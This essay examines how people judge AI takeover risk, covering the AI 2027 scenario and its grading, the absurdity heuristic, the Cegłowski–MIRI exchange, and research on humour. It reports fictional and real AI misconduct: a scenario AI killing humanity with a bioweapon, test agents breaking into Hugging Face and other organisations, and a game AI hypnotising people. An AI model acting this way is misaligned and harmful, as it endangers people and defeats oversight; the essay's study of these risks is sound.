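Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts, and published the results the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 percent,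 more than three times as high. Yet any future in which both things happen is also one in which relations end. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

Students made the same mistake about floods. They gave a 2.2 percent chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1 percent chance to an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

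According to Tversky and Kahneman, the added detail makes the scenario seem more likely because it supplies a cause. It's hard to imagine two superpowers breaking off relations for no particular reason, but easy to imagine it after an invasion. People therefore start with the probability of a break if Russia invades, and don't reduce it enough to account for the chance that Russia won't invade.

An added detail can make a scenario seem more probable when it appears to explain the event. In one study, researchers asked students about Mr F., a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 percent said it was more probable that he'd had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he'd had a heart attack. This is a mistake, because the second possibility includes the first, but his age seems to explain the heart attack. When the question instead gave the age of an unrelated man,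 Mr G., as over 55, only 29 percent made the mistake.

A failure of imagination may explain part of the difference between the two groups of forecasters. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted himself, and the mention of Poland may have reminded people of a route to a diplomatic crisis that the other group hadn't considered. In that case the other group's estimate was too low, and the detail helped those who saw it to make a better one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the students chose the wrong statement about Mr F. even though they saw both side by side.

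Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but not for judging how likely it was. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain of likely steps will happen, and to underestimate the chance of an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, has only a 35 percent chance of working. A system with twenty independent ways to fail, each with a 3 percent chance, has a 46 percent chance of failing.

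People who find a detailed story of AI takeover convincing should trust that feeling less than they'd like to. If they find one step ridiculous, though, they have rejected only that version of events, and there may be many others. Yudkowsky, who did much to spread the paperclip scenario, himself warned against trusting detailed stories. In *Burdensome Details*, he worried that futurists might produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories" and that people would believe them.

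### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a detailed future history of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems take over more and more of its research, and China steals one of them. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has an AI far better than people at every intellectual task and signs that it can't be trusted, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the committee slows down and people survive.

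AI 2027 is full of specific details, such as a 10,000-person protest in Washington, a Chinese data centre at a named nuclear power plant, and an assistant that orders a burrito. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts, and they joke on the website that he wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones.

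They had several reasons to be so specific. Claims about the future are often too vague to check, and concrete predictions would let people see years later who was right. Working through the whole story also made them notice questions they had missed. For example, they tried for some time to write a happy ending in which the world pauses long enough to be confident that its AI is safe, but couldn't find one with believable politics.

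The team also wanted people to read the scenario. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun that the story's events were the team's best guess, and that Alexander's rewriting then made it more entertaining. If so, Alexander made the forecast more vivid without changing its predictions.

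Kokotajlo and Lifland knew that this detail made their scenario less likely. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways. Lifland told AXRP that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, and he put the chance of an AI ending up with the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He even doubts a crucial step in the darker ending. He thinks an AI with the wrong goals is less likely than not to kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

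Lifland also defended the strange events in the story. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the most likely development will never include it. But the chance that it happens at least once in 30 months is about 60 percent. A story in which nothing odd ever happens can therefore be less realistic overall, even though each month in it is more plausible. Lifland said the drawback is that every strange event gives critics something to attack.

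### Did readers get the right message?

*AI 2027* got a lot of attention. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Lifland and his co-authors also offered prizes for alternative scenarios to encourage others to disagree in the same detail, but he found the entries less exciting than he had hoped.

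The most memorable detail of AI 2027 was the year in its title, which many readers took for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note saying that 2027 had been the authors' modal, or single most likely, year for the arrival of AI that can match people in all areas. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's was 2028. The distinction is important because the most likely year can still be unlikely. If 2027 has a 15 percent chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the modal year, but there is still an 85 percent chance that this AI does not arrive in 2027.

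Lifland thinks the title still did some good, because it made people take seriously the idea that such systems could arrive soon. He also thinks it drew some people into AI safety work and gave them a clearer picture of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that the story won brief media attention without public action because people tend to underestimate exponential growth and so find it unrealistic. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't question people who had read the story. Both claims could be true, since a few hundred new researchers would matter a lot to a small field but wouldn't show up in a national poll.

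### How accurate was it?

As promised, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, compares the story's account of 2025 with what happened. It estimates that measurable progress moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judges most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

AI 2027's forecasts varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best AI system would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now thought the real gap was 2 months at most.

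The headline figure of 65 percent also depends on the averaging method, which gives each category of prediction equal weight. If each prediction counts equally instead, the average is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. The researchers preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and some of the grades for those without numbers required judgement. One prediction in the story was that chatbots in normal use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The project listed this as a possible counterexample, but noted that the prediction had excluded behaviour that users deliberately encouraged, and that it was unclear how far that exclusion applied to Grok.

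If progress continued at 65 percent of the pace in the story, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow. But 2025 was the easiest part of the story to get right, since they had based it largely on existing trends. They warned at the time that everything after 2026 was much less certain. The theft, the committee's vote and the biological weapon all come later, so readers can learn little about them from a grade for 2025.

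## When does a strange-sounding scenario make people dismiss the argument behind it?

Lifland accepted that every strange event in *AI 2027* would give critics something to attack. But many people stop listening before they consider any particular event, because the idea that a computer might kill everyone sounds silly to them. Sandberg called this reaction the silliness heuristic, and it isn't always a mistake.

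### Four ways to sound silly

In his post for Practical Ethics, Sandberg divided silliness into four kinds, including epistemic and practical silliness. A claim is epistemically silly if it sounds like nonsense, goes against common sense or has too few credible experts behind it. Practical silliness applies to claims that would change nothing for the listener even if they were true. A nurse with two children and a night shift may find superintelligence silly in this sense, however likely it is.

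An idea seems socially silly when people avoid it because taking it seriously would make them look foolish or associate them with a group they look down on. It seems politically silly when it has few supporters, offends something people hold sacred, or seems harmful to discuss. A worldwide halt to AI research could sound politically silly even to someone who thought it would work.

A government minister might privately find an AI takeover plausible and still avoid the subject, because she doesn't want her photograph printed next to a picture of a red-eyed robot. Better evidence would do little to change this, because she is waiting for other ministers to bring it up first.

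Her case also shows how Sandberg's idea differs from the older absurdity heuristic, which is mainly about epistemic silliness. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes that heuristic as the mirror image of representativeness, which means judging something's likelihood by how closely it resembles a typical case. An egg that unscrambles itself resembles nothing anyone has seen, so people correctly judge it impossible.

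Yudkowsky thought the absurdity heuristic misleads people in three situations. They may know a law that overrides appearances, such as the one that makes a helium balloon rise although most objects fall. They may have good data that contradict a common-sense rule. Or they may be judging a period so distant that today's sense of what is normal doesn't apply. In 1913, prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for his "absurd" claim that people would soon be able to send a human voice across the Atlantic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*, gives another example of a man who rejects evolution without further thought because he finds it obvious that monkeys can't turn into humans.

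Yudkowsky also claimed that, over the last few centuries, people who called predictions absurd would have done better to say "I don't know". A commenter objected that he had chosen his examples from the absurd predictions that came true. This matters because his claim depends on how many such predictions came true. Suppose a mocker gives each of 20 absurd-sounding predictions a 1 percent chance, and an agnostic gives each one 50 percent. Each person's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If two of the predictions come true, the mocker's score is nearly 90 times as high as the agnostic's. If three come true, the mocker's score is slightly lower than the agnostic's. By this measure, Yudkowsky's claim holds only if at least about 15 percent of such predictions came true, and he didn't count them. But someone who gave every prediction a 10 percent chance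 would beat both of them in either case, so calling a prediction "unlikely" is much safer than calling it "absurd".

### When people can't picture it

Some people may dismiss the possibility of an AI takeover because they have tried to imagine one and failed. Psychologists knew by the early 1980s that imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely. In one study, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of a 1985 study), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues examined what happens when an event is hard to imagine.

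Researchers told students about a disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. The symptoms were easy to picture for some students, such as headaches and aching muscles, and hard to picture for others, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who had only read about the disease, those who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to.

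This is probably because people treat their own difficulty as information. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of research on messages that are easy or hard to process, describes a similar result by Alexander Rothman and Norbert Schwarz, who asked people to recall either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. People with no family history of it felt *less* at risk after recalling eight, although they had listed more reasons to worry. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding eight examples as a sign that they weren't in much danger.

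Telling a friend to "just imagine" a program on a server killing everyone on Earth may do more harm than good. The friend pictures the server, can't think what the program would do next, and feels more confident that nothing would happen. Supplying the next step may help, for example that the program pays a stranger online to do something for it.

Across 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate pathway to it, which is by definition lower than the total. The forecasters in Istanbul, who were told of an invasion of Poland but not its probability, made the opposite mistake. A story about one route to disaster might therefore make AI risk seem larger, while a report that puts a small probability on each of five routes might make it seem smaller.

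These are guesses about AI, since Sherman and colleagues studied a disease. An inflamed liver is hard to imagine, but nobody finds it ridiculous.

### The best case for ridicule

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski told an audience in Zagreb in October 2016 that they should resist AI risk even if they couldn't refute it. In the text of the talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he called it "the idea that eats smart people". He first set out Bostrom's argument in six premises:

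1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what it does.
3. Minds far more intelligent than ours are possible.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of a computer, not of a person.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski imagined a robot comedian that improves itself over a weekend until humanity dies laughing at its jokes. He called this a caricature and meant it to help people resist the argument.

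Cegłowski also described visitors in robes who come to the door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems airtight. He distinguished the inside view, which judges an argument on its merits, from the outside view, which considers who is making it and how such stories usually end. On the inside view the householder should believe the visitors, but on the outside view they are a cult. Cegłowski thought AI risk failed on both views, but his outside view is what makes ridicule look reasonable.

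A forum post, *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, tries to turn the same gut feeling into an argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Together with Cegłowski's talk, it suggests the following case:

1. Most strange warnings of doom turn out to be false.
2. Clever people can make false claims convincing, so a good argument proves little.
3. Human prosperity has grown for about 12,000 years, and extinction would break the trend.
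4. The warning sounds like science fiction.
5. The people who give the warning gain attention and money if others believe it.

Someone who accepts all this can reject the warning without finding a mistake in it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, accepted that strangeness counts against an idea at first, but its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that the same reasoning would have rejected the Wright brothers, since most people who thought they could fly were wrong. Missing every "first" does little harm where experiments are cheap, because somebody will soon demonstrate it, but this isn't true of extinction.

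The claim about clever arguments, which Cegłowski borrowed from Alexander, is harder to answer. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander recalls reading the fringe historian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding his arguments obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to those. Other fringe historians convinced him just as thoroughly but contradicted one another, so he decided to stop judging such arguments and trust the professors.

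Alexander thought this was the right policy for most people most of the time, but he recognized that if everyone followed it, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong. The policy also works less well when the professors disagree, as they do about AI.

The 12,000-year trend is weaker evidence than it looks. One commenter noted that it measures production, so automated factories could continue it without any people. The curve in the post is also a function of the years left until 2047, so it can't be used to forecast 2047 or later. And people can only observe a history in which humans have survived so far.

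The point about science fiction relies on a selection effect. Suppose there are 100 ideas about the future, 50 good and 50 bad, and half of each group come from science fiction. People hear about an idea if it is good or if it made a good story, so they miss only the 25 bad ideas that never appeared in fiction. Of the 75 ideas they hear, 50 are good, or 67 percent. Of the 50 they hear that come from fiction, 25 are good, or 50 percent. Learning that an idea comes from science fiction should therefore lower their confidence that it is good from 67 percent to 50 percent, even though science fiction writers in this example are no worse than anyone else at predicting the future.

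A figure of 50 percent is not much reason to dismiss an argument as silly. The unsigned essay *Don’t be silly* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that design better machines and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

People who warn about AI would want others to believe them whether or not they were right, so their motives don't show whether they are. MIRI compares two clowns, one who says 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says it is 5. The word "clown" applies equally to both, so using it can't show which one is wrong.

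The forum post described the case for ridicule as extremely strong, but the arguments for AI risk as at least as strong. In a comment, its writer guessed that Yudkowsky's model implied a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. His own guess was about 60 percent, after allowing for how often theories fail. Someone can therefore accept the argument from ridicule and still be very worried about AI.

### The arguments inside the jokes

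Cegłowski also raised eleven objections to the argument itself, mostly as jokes, and MIRI answered all of them. Four of the exchanges show how much reasoning the jokes contain.

| Cegłowski's objection | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking couldn't talk his cat into a carrier, so great intelligence doesn't bring control. | People are easier to persuade than cats, and a program with an internet connection could hire someone to move the cat. |
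| Complex minds have complex motives, so a paperclip maximiser might spend its time writing poems about paperclips. | A machine that ranks its plans by the number of paperclips they produce would prefer a factory. |
| His most brilliant roommate only played video games, so a superintelligence might lack ambition. | Limited ambitions may be possible, but companies profit from systems that do more, so someone has to work out how to build in the limits. |
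| Engineers can't even make a secure webcam, so they won't manage to program perfect ethics. | That is a good reason to avoid any plan that requires perfection on the first try. |

Cegłowski's cat joke works partly because the audience tries to picture Hawking succeeding and can't. MIRI's reply gives them something to picture. His webcam example, however, supports the case for AI risk. If engineers can't build secure software, a very powerful AI is more likely to go wrong, and Cegłowski needs some other reason to think that nobody will build one.

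### How much should absurdity count?

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and the easiest way to apply it is to count cases. Suppose someone hears 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. Half of the false warnings and a quarter of the true ones sound absurd, which makes 450 false and 25 true. If he knows only that a warning sounds absurd, the chance that it is true is 25 in 475, or about 5 percent. Without that information the chance would be 10 percent, so he is right to take absurdity into account.

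Now suppose reporters and film-makers have retold the warnings until 90 percent of the false ones and 80 percent of the true ones sound absurd.

| | True and absurd | False and absurd | Chance that an absurd warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retelling | 25 | 450 | 5.3% |
| After retelling | 80 | 810 | 9.0% |

His belief should now fall only from 10 percent to 9. The warnings sound sillier than before, but their silliness is weaker evidence that they are false, because false warnings now sound absurd only 1.125 times as often as true ones, down from twice as often before the retelling. Sandberg's Terminator headlines are an example of such retelling, since picture editors would have used the same robot whether the argument was good or bad.

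Suppose a reader gives a warning a 10 percent chance of being true. By the same arithmetic, its absurd sound justifies lowering that to 1 percent, a confident dismissal, only if false warnings sound absurd 11 times as often as true ones. If half of false warnings sound absurd, fewer than one in twenty true warnings can. That is hard to believe of predictions about technology, given how strange a transatlantic phone call sounded in 1913. These numbers are invented, and the starting point matters too. If false warnings sound absurd only twice as often as true ones, someone who starts at 0.1 percent ends at about 0.05 percent and will see no reason to read further.

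MIRI says that once a reader has read the argument, its quality should largely replace the first impression. Similarly, a fever suggests an infection, but it matters much less to a doctor once a reliable blood test has come back. Alexander's experience with Velikovsky suggests that many readers can't judge arguments reliably. If false arguments convince them as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and they should keep the belief they had before. MIRI and Cegłowski therefore disagree partly about AI and partly about how well people can judge an argument in a field they don't know.

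Even a reader who can't judge the argument has to decide whether somebody should investigate it. Sandberg thought the effort put into investigating a claim should depend on how likely it is and how much it would matter if true. If astronomers disagreed about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would pay for more observations even if the chance were only 5 percent. Cegłowski complained that AI alarmists multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities until they can justify anything. He is right to distrust that reasoning, but 5 percent is not a tiny probability.

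### Can researchers avoid sounding silly?

Sandberg considered four ways to avoid the reaction, each with a drawback. One is for researchers to be so boring that no newspaper will cover them. He suggested the phrase "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", which nobody would illustrate with a picture of the Terminator, but work described that way would also get no funding and lead to no action.

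People with a strange-sounding argument could present it only to important people. Sandberg thought this would fail because education and status don't keep anyone from dismissing ideas that sound strange, and important people often have more to lose by looking foolish.

Researchers can play down whatever sounds radical, but the radical part may be the reason the research matters. Sandberg expected those who play it down to end up trying to silence colleagues who mention it. Playing it down may also do harm outside universities. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* claims that the heads of AI companies mostly escape accountability for trying to build a superintelligence because the plan sounds ludicrous. If that is true, researchers who leave out the strange part also leave out what the companies have said they intend to do.

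Sandberg preferred to build up slowly, leading people from one sensible claim to the next until they reach a conclusion they would once have laughed at. He admitted that this doesn't fit into a soundbite and may take a lifetime. A reporter can also skip the earlier steps and print only the conclusion. Someone with three minutes on the radio can still use a little of this method, for instance by starting with a computer that caused trouble by following its instructions exactly. Sandberg didn't test any of these methods, but his preference makes sense if the problem is epistemic silliness. Building up slowly would do less for the minister, who already finds the conclusion plausible.

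### What happens when the strange thing happens?

In June 2026, nearly ten years after Cegłowski gave his talk, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it for a new audience. The article included his description of AI risk as "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment.

The following month, OpenAI found that AI agents in one of its security tests had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

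Yudkowsky wrote that people find it hard to trust a calculation with an apparently absurd result until they see it confirmed, as when a balloon rises. The incidents confirm only part of the argument about AI risk. They weaken Cegłowski's objection that an AI on a server would lack agency in the world, because these systems acted on the world through a network. They don't show that an AI could redesign itself over a weekend or would want to kill anyone. A columnist could therefore take seriously the idea that software can escape from a test and still ridicule the idea of extinction.

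Some people who mock a scenario also say what would change their minds. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he'll worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. As evidence that superintelligence isn't close, he noted that the best coding models struggled to produce much more than basic demos. Those models have improved a great deal since then, so his evidence is out of date, although people still dispute whether AI systems could design far more capable successors on their own. Newport could change his mind without abandoning the comparison. Someone who objects to the robes has set no such condition, because a break-in wouldn't change what the visitors are wearing.

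It isn't yet clear whether the incidents have changed how commentators write about AI risk. Asking them may not settle it, since one reader commented under Sandberg's post that when a silly risk comes true, people start calling it a black swan, and that some will admit they dismissed it but nobody will admit they laughed at it. A better test would be to collect what the same columnists published before and after July 2026, remove the dates and any mention of the incidents, and ask readers to rate how mocking each piece is.

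## Do jokes and satire make people take AI risk more or less seriously?

Jokes about AI risk have different targets. People who worry about AI tell the joke about the robot that cooks the family cat, while Cegłowski's joke about robed visitors mocks such people. When a chatbot recommends putting glue on pizza, people laugh at the AI itself. These jokes may not all have the same effect on how seriously people take the danger, and the best evidence is about jokes made by the person delivering the message.

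### A scientist posts a cartoon

*Wit meets wisdom* (Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2025) reports a study from October 2020 in which 2,212 Americans saw a screenshot of a Twitter conversation about AI. A fictional scientist, Dr. Jamie Devon, started the conversation with a cartoon of two self-driving cars, and two other fictional users replied.

The researchers randomly varied the humour in the cartoon. One version gave information about the technology without a joke. In another, the cars presented the information themselves, as if they were people. In a satirical version, reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Using humor in communication helps scientists connect, build trust*, one car can easily adjust to another "unless the slab of meat inside interferes with its A.I. mode". In the last version, the cars told the joke.

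People then rated the conversation on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with the version without a joke, the talking cars and the satire each raised amusement by only 0.32 points, and the two together raised it by 0.53. The version people saw explained 1.3 percent of the variation in their amusement (an eta squared of 0.013). Even the version without a joke scored about 4.3, above the midpoint, so people may have been rating how much they enjoyed the post rather than whether it made them laugh.

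People who were more amused also liked Devon more and rated the conversation as a more legitimate and appropriate source of science information. Each extra point of amusement went with about half a point more on both ratings. Frank and colleagues concluded that a funny scientist can still seem like a legitimate source, but they worried that a funny enough speaker could gain authority on a subject without knowing much about it.

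But the researchers could randomly assign only the cartoons, not how amusing people found them. Someone who loves science may enjoy almost anything a scientist posts, and would have liked and trusted Devon without the joke. Other people give everything high ratings. Either tendency would produce the same correlation even if amusement changed nobody's opinion. Frank and colleagues themselves caution against reading the link as causal.

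### Did the joke help?

Random assignment lets us compare people who saw a joke with those who didn't. The published coefficients split each joke's effect on legitimacy into the part that goes through amusement and the difference that remains between equally amused people who did and didn't see the joke. Adding the two gives the total effect.

| Version | Through amusement | Remaining difference | Total effect on legitimacy |
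|---|---|---|---|
| Talking cars | +0.15 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Satire | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Both | +0.24 | −0.33 | −0.09 |

All three totals are slightly negative, but with about 550 people in each group, a difference of less than about 0.2 could easily be chance. The same sum for how much people liked Devon gives totals between −0.04 and −0.07, so the jokes made no clear difference to either rating.

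Among equally amused people, those who had seen a joke rated the conversation as less legitimate. A joke that falls flat may therefore make a scientist somewhat less credible. If amusement makes a post seem more legitimate, the satire needed to raise amusement by about 0.43 points, rather than 0.32, to offset this loss of legitimacy.

Frank and colleagues also tested the reverse explanation, that the jokes made people like Devon and liking Devon made them more amused. They found no sign of this and took that as support for their own account. But the jokes had almost no effect on how much people liked Devon, so the reverse explanation would have failed whatever effect amusement has.

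The publicity made two claims that the coefficients don't support. The University of Georgia announced that audiences are more likely to find researchers trustworthy when they use humour. A caption in Physics Today's *Humor helps convey science study suggests* said that people rated the comical post as more legitimate than the humourless one.

Frank and colleagues used only gentle satire, to avoid a backlash. They didn't ask whether the cartoon made anyone more or less worried about AI, and people can like a scientist without taking her warning seriously.

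### "It's just a joke"

In 2007, the communication researcher Robin Nabi and two colleagues published two experiments that help explain why funny messages may not persuade people. In the first, 212 students read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier tended to like Maher more, follow his argument more closely and argue with him less in their heads, all of which should make a message more persuasive. But they were also more likely to treat the monologue as just a joke with no bearing on their own opinions, which the researchers called message discounting.

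In the second experiment, 204 students read a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. The researchers varied how funny it was and whether they attributed it to a comedian. Students read the funny and serious versions about equally carefully but discounted the funny ones more. The funny versions were no more persuasive at first, but a week later they had gained influence, a pattern psychologists call a sleeper effect.

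An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a serious message would move a reader's opinion by 10 points, but her objections take away 5. A funny message with the same content keeps her busy following the joke, so her objections take away only 1 point, but she discounts it by another 4 because it was only a joke. Both messages move her by 5 points at first. If she later forgets that the funny one was a joke but remembers its content, its effect rises to 9 points.

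This could help a joke about AI only if the joke contains something worth remembering. People who forget that the cat dinner was a joke still remember a robot that followed incomplete instructions, whereas a Terminator meme leaves them with a robot with red eyes. One experiment with 204 students is also limited evidence for the effect.

Jokes can also make a problem seem less serious. McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015), in *Not a Problem*, compared funny and serious versions of public service advertisements. People who saw the funny version thought the issue was less important to solve than people who saw the serious version did. The researchers then worked with a nonprofit that teaches young adults about sexual health, and found that funny advertisements prompted fewer people to look for information than a serious one did.

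McGraw and colleagues had expected this because people associate humour with situations that aren't serious. Listeners have some reason to infer that a joking speaker isn't worried, since people seldom joke about a fire while evacuating a building. An AI researcher who jokes about extinction may be coping with real fear, but a stranger could easily conclude that she doesn't believe her own warning.

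A funny advertisement, like a vivid article, can still do more good overall if it reaches enough extra people, and there is some evidence that humour attracts them. Cacciatore, Yeo and colleagues found in *That's some positive energy* that people who were more amused by a scientist's post were more likely to comment. In *Funny, Felt, Familiar*, Bunquin (2025) examined 1,025 TikTok science videos and found more engagement with those that used humour, borrowed material from other media or copied popular formats.

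Bunquin then tested whether memes also change beliefs, with 610 Americans aged 18 to 25. Each watched a video about penicillin allergies that lasted less than a minute. All versions used the same script by a real allergist, but one added memes, sound effects and trending music. Viewers found that version funnier, rating it 2.6 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the plainer versions. But they rated the allergies about as risky, and the doctor about as warm and competent, as other viewers did.

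Viewers who were more amused saw slightly more risk, but the funnier video didn't raise average perceived risk. Someone who looked only at the correlation between amusement and perceived risk would have concluded that the memes made people see more risk.

None of these researchers used a joke about human extinction. A joke about killer robots can suggest that the whole subject is fiction, whereas a joke about allergies can't, because everyone knows that allergies exist. This is a reason to expect people to discount the robot joke more.

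### Who is the joke on?

Satire is riskier because it usually attacks someone. In *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025) played 723 people audio clips about renewable energy in which a scientist used gentle satire, harsh satire or none. People who heard satire found the clip more aggressive, and those who perceived more aggression trusted the scientist less. A safety researcher who ridicules the head of an AI company might therefore please people who already agree with her but lose the trust of some others.

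People don't always agree on who a satirist is mocking. In 2009, Heather LaMarre and two colleagues published an experiment in which 332 people watched Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a conservative television pundit with a straight face. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but liberals were more likely to think he was being satirical, while conservatives were more likely to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said.

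Deadpan jokes about AI could be just as ambiguous. Suppose someone makes a fake advertisement in which a cheerful AI company promises to replace its customers by 2030. A viewer who fears AI may see an attack on the company, while one who finds that fear ridiculous may see a parody of the people who hold it. Both can share the advertisement without changing their minds about AI.

The evidence on climate comedy is more encouraging. Frank and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Kaltenbacher and Drews, among other work, as evidence that humour can engage people with a divisive subject without alienating them. In one television sketch, for example, John Oliver made fun of debates that give climate scientists and sceptics equal time by staging one with 97 scientists against three sceptics. In an experiment published in 2017, Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight found that watching the sketch strengthened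 people's belief in global warming and their impression that most scientists accept it.

Oliver's sketch may have worked because viewers can't get the joke without noticing how lopsided the numbers are. Even someone who dismisses it as comedy has learned something. An AI campaigner couldn't copy it directly, since experts disagree much more about extinction from AI than about whether the climate is warming, but she could look for a joke that is funny only to people who understand the argument.

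It's harder to say how jokes about people who worry about AI affect audiences, because Frank, Yeo and LaMarre all asked what audiences thought of the person joking, not of the people being mocked. Researchers could test this by having half the participants read Cegłowski's story about the robes, then giving everyone the same argument about AI risk. They should ask how convincing the argument is and how embarrassed participants would be to repeat it to a colleague. Mockery might keep people quiet without changing what they believe, as it does with the minister who fears the picture of the red-eyed robot.

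### A monster with a smiley face

Some jokes about AI started among people who follow the field closely. Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, which makes it more helpful and polite. In December 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew the model after the first stage as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster with many eyes from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. After the second stage, it was the same monster with a small smiley face attached.

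The drawing contains a real argument. The second stage changes how a model behaves, but the model's polite behavior doesn't reveal what is going on inside it. This is also the worry behind inner alignment. Tetraspace told the New York Times in 2023 that comparing a model to a shoggoth didn't necessarily mean the model was evil, only that people might be unable to understand its true nature.

Most people who see a monster behind a mask will probably conclude that it's evil anyway. Knowing Lovecraft's work doesn't help, because his shoggoths were slaves who rebelled against their makers. The drawing therefore has the same problem as Musk's demon. It works well as a joke between people who already know how developers train a model, but other people mostly see a monster.

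Frank Lantz's 2017 game *Universal Paperclips* needs less explanation because the player is the AI. At first the player clicks a button to make paperclips one at a time, and sells them to buy wire and machines. Solving people's problems earns their trust, which the player can use to get more processors and memory. Curing male baldness earns more trust than curing cancer. Eventually the player releases drones that hypnotise everyone, turns the Earth into paperclips and sends probes into space to do the same to the rest of the universe.

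Universal Paperclips is much better than a caricature because players discover instrumental convergence for themselves instead of reading about it. They never have to decide to be evil, since each step is the obvious way to make more paperclips. The game's designer, Frank Lantz, told Wired that an addictive game gives people first-hand experience of being in the grip of an arbitrary goal.

The game held many players' attention, but its popularity doesn't show that they became more worried about AI. Some may have finished it without thinking about AI risk at all. Message discounting may also apply to games, perhaps more strongly, because people play them to get away from serious problems.

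### Laughing at AI's mistakes

In 2024, Google's search engine showed users advice to eat at least one small rock a day and to use glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. The rock advice came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the glue advice from an 11-year-old comment on Reddit. Chatbots also kept miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" as two.

Sarkar (2025) argues in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, an essay without data, that absurd AI answers like these are in a sense correct. Anyone who asks how many rocks to eat already knows the answer and wants something funny to show other people, so a sensible reply would disappoint them. According to Google, practically nobody asked the question before the screenshots spread. People who share the AI's answer as a warning have to imagine a naive user who might believe it.

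Sarkar doesn't mind people laughing at AI's mistakes. He doubts that the jokes distract from serious questions about AI, since plenty of people discuss those too, and he expects most people to distinguish a viral mistake from the technology as a whole. But he notes that the jokes can help someone dismiss a concern, as in "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!" Laughing together at AI can also reassure people that they are still in control.

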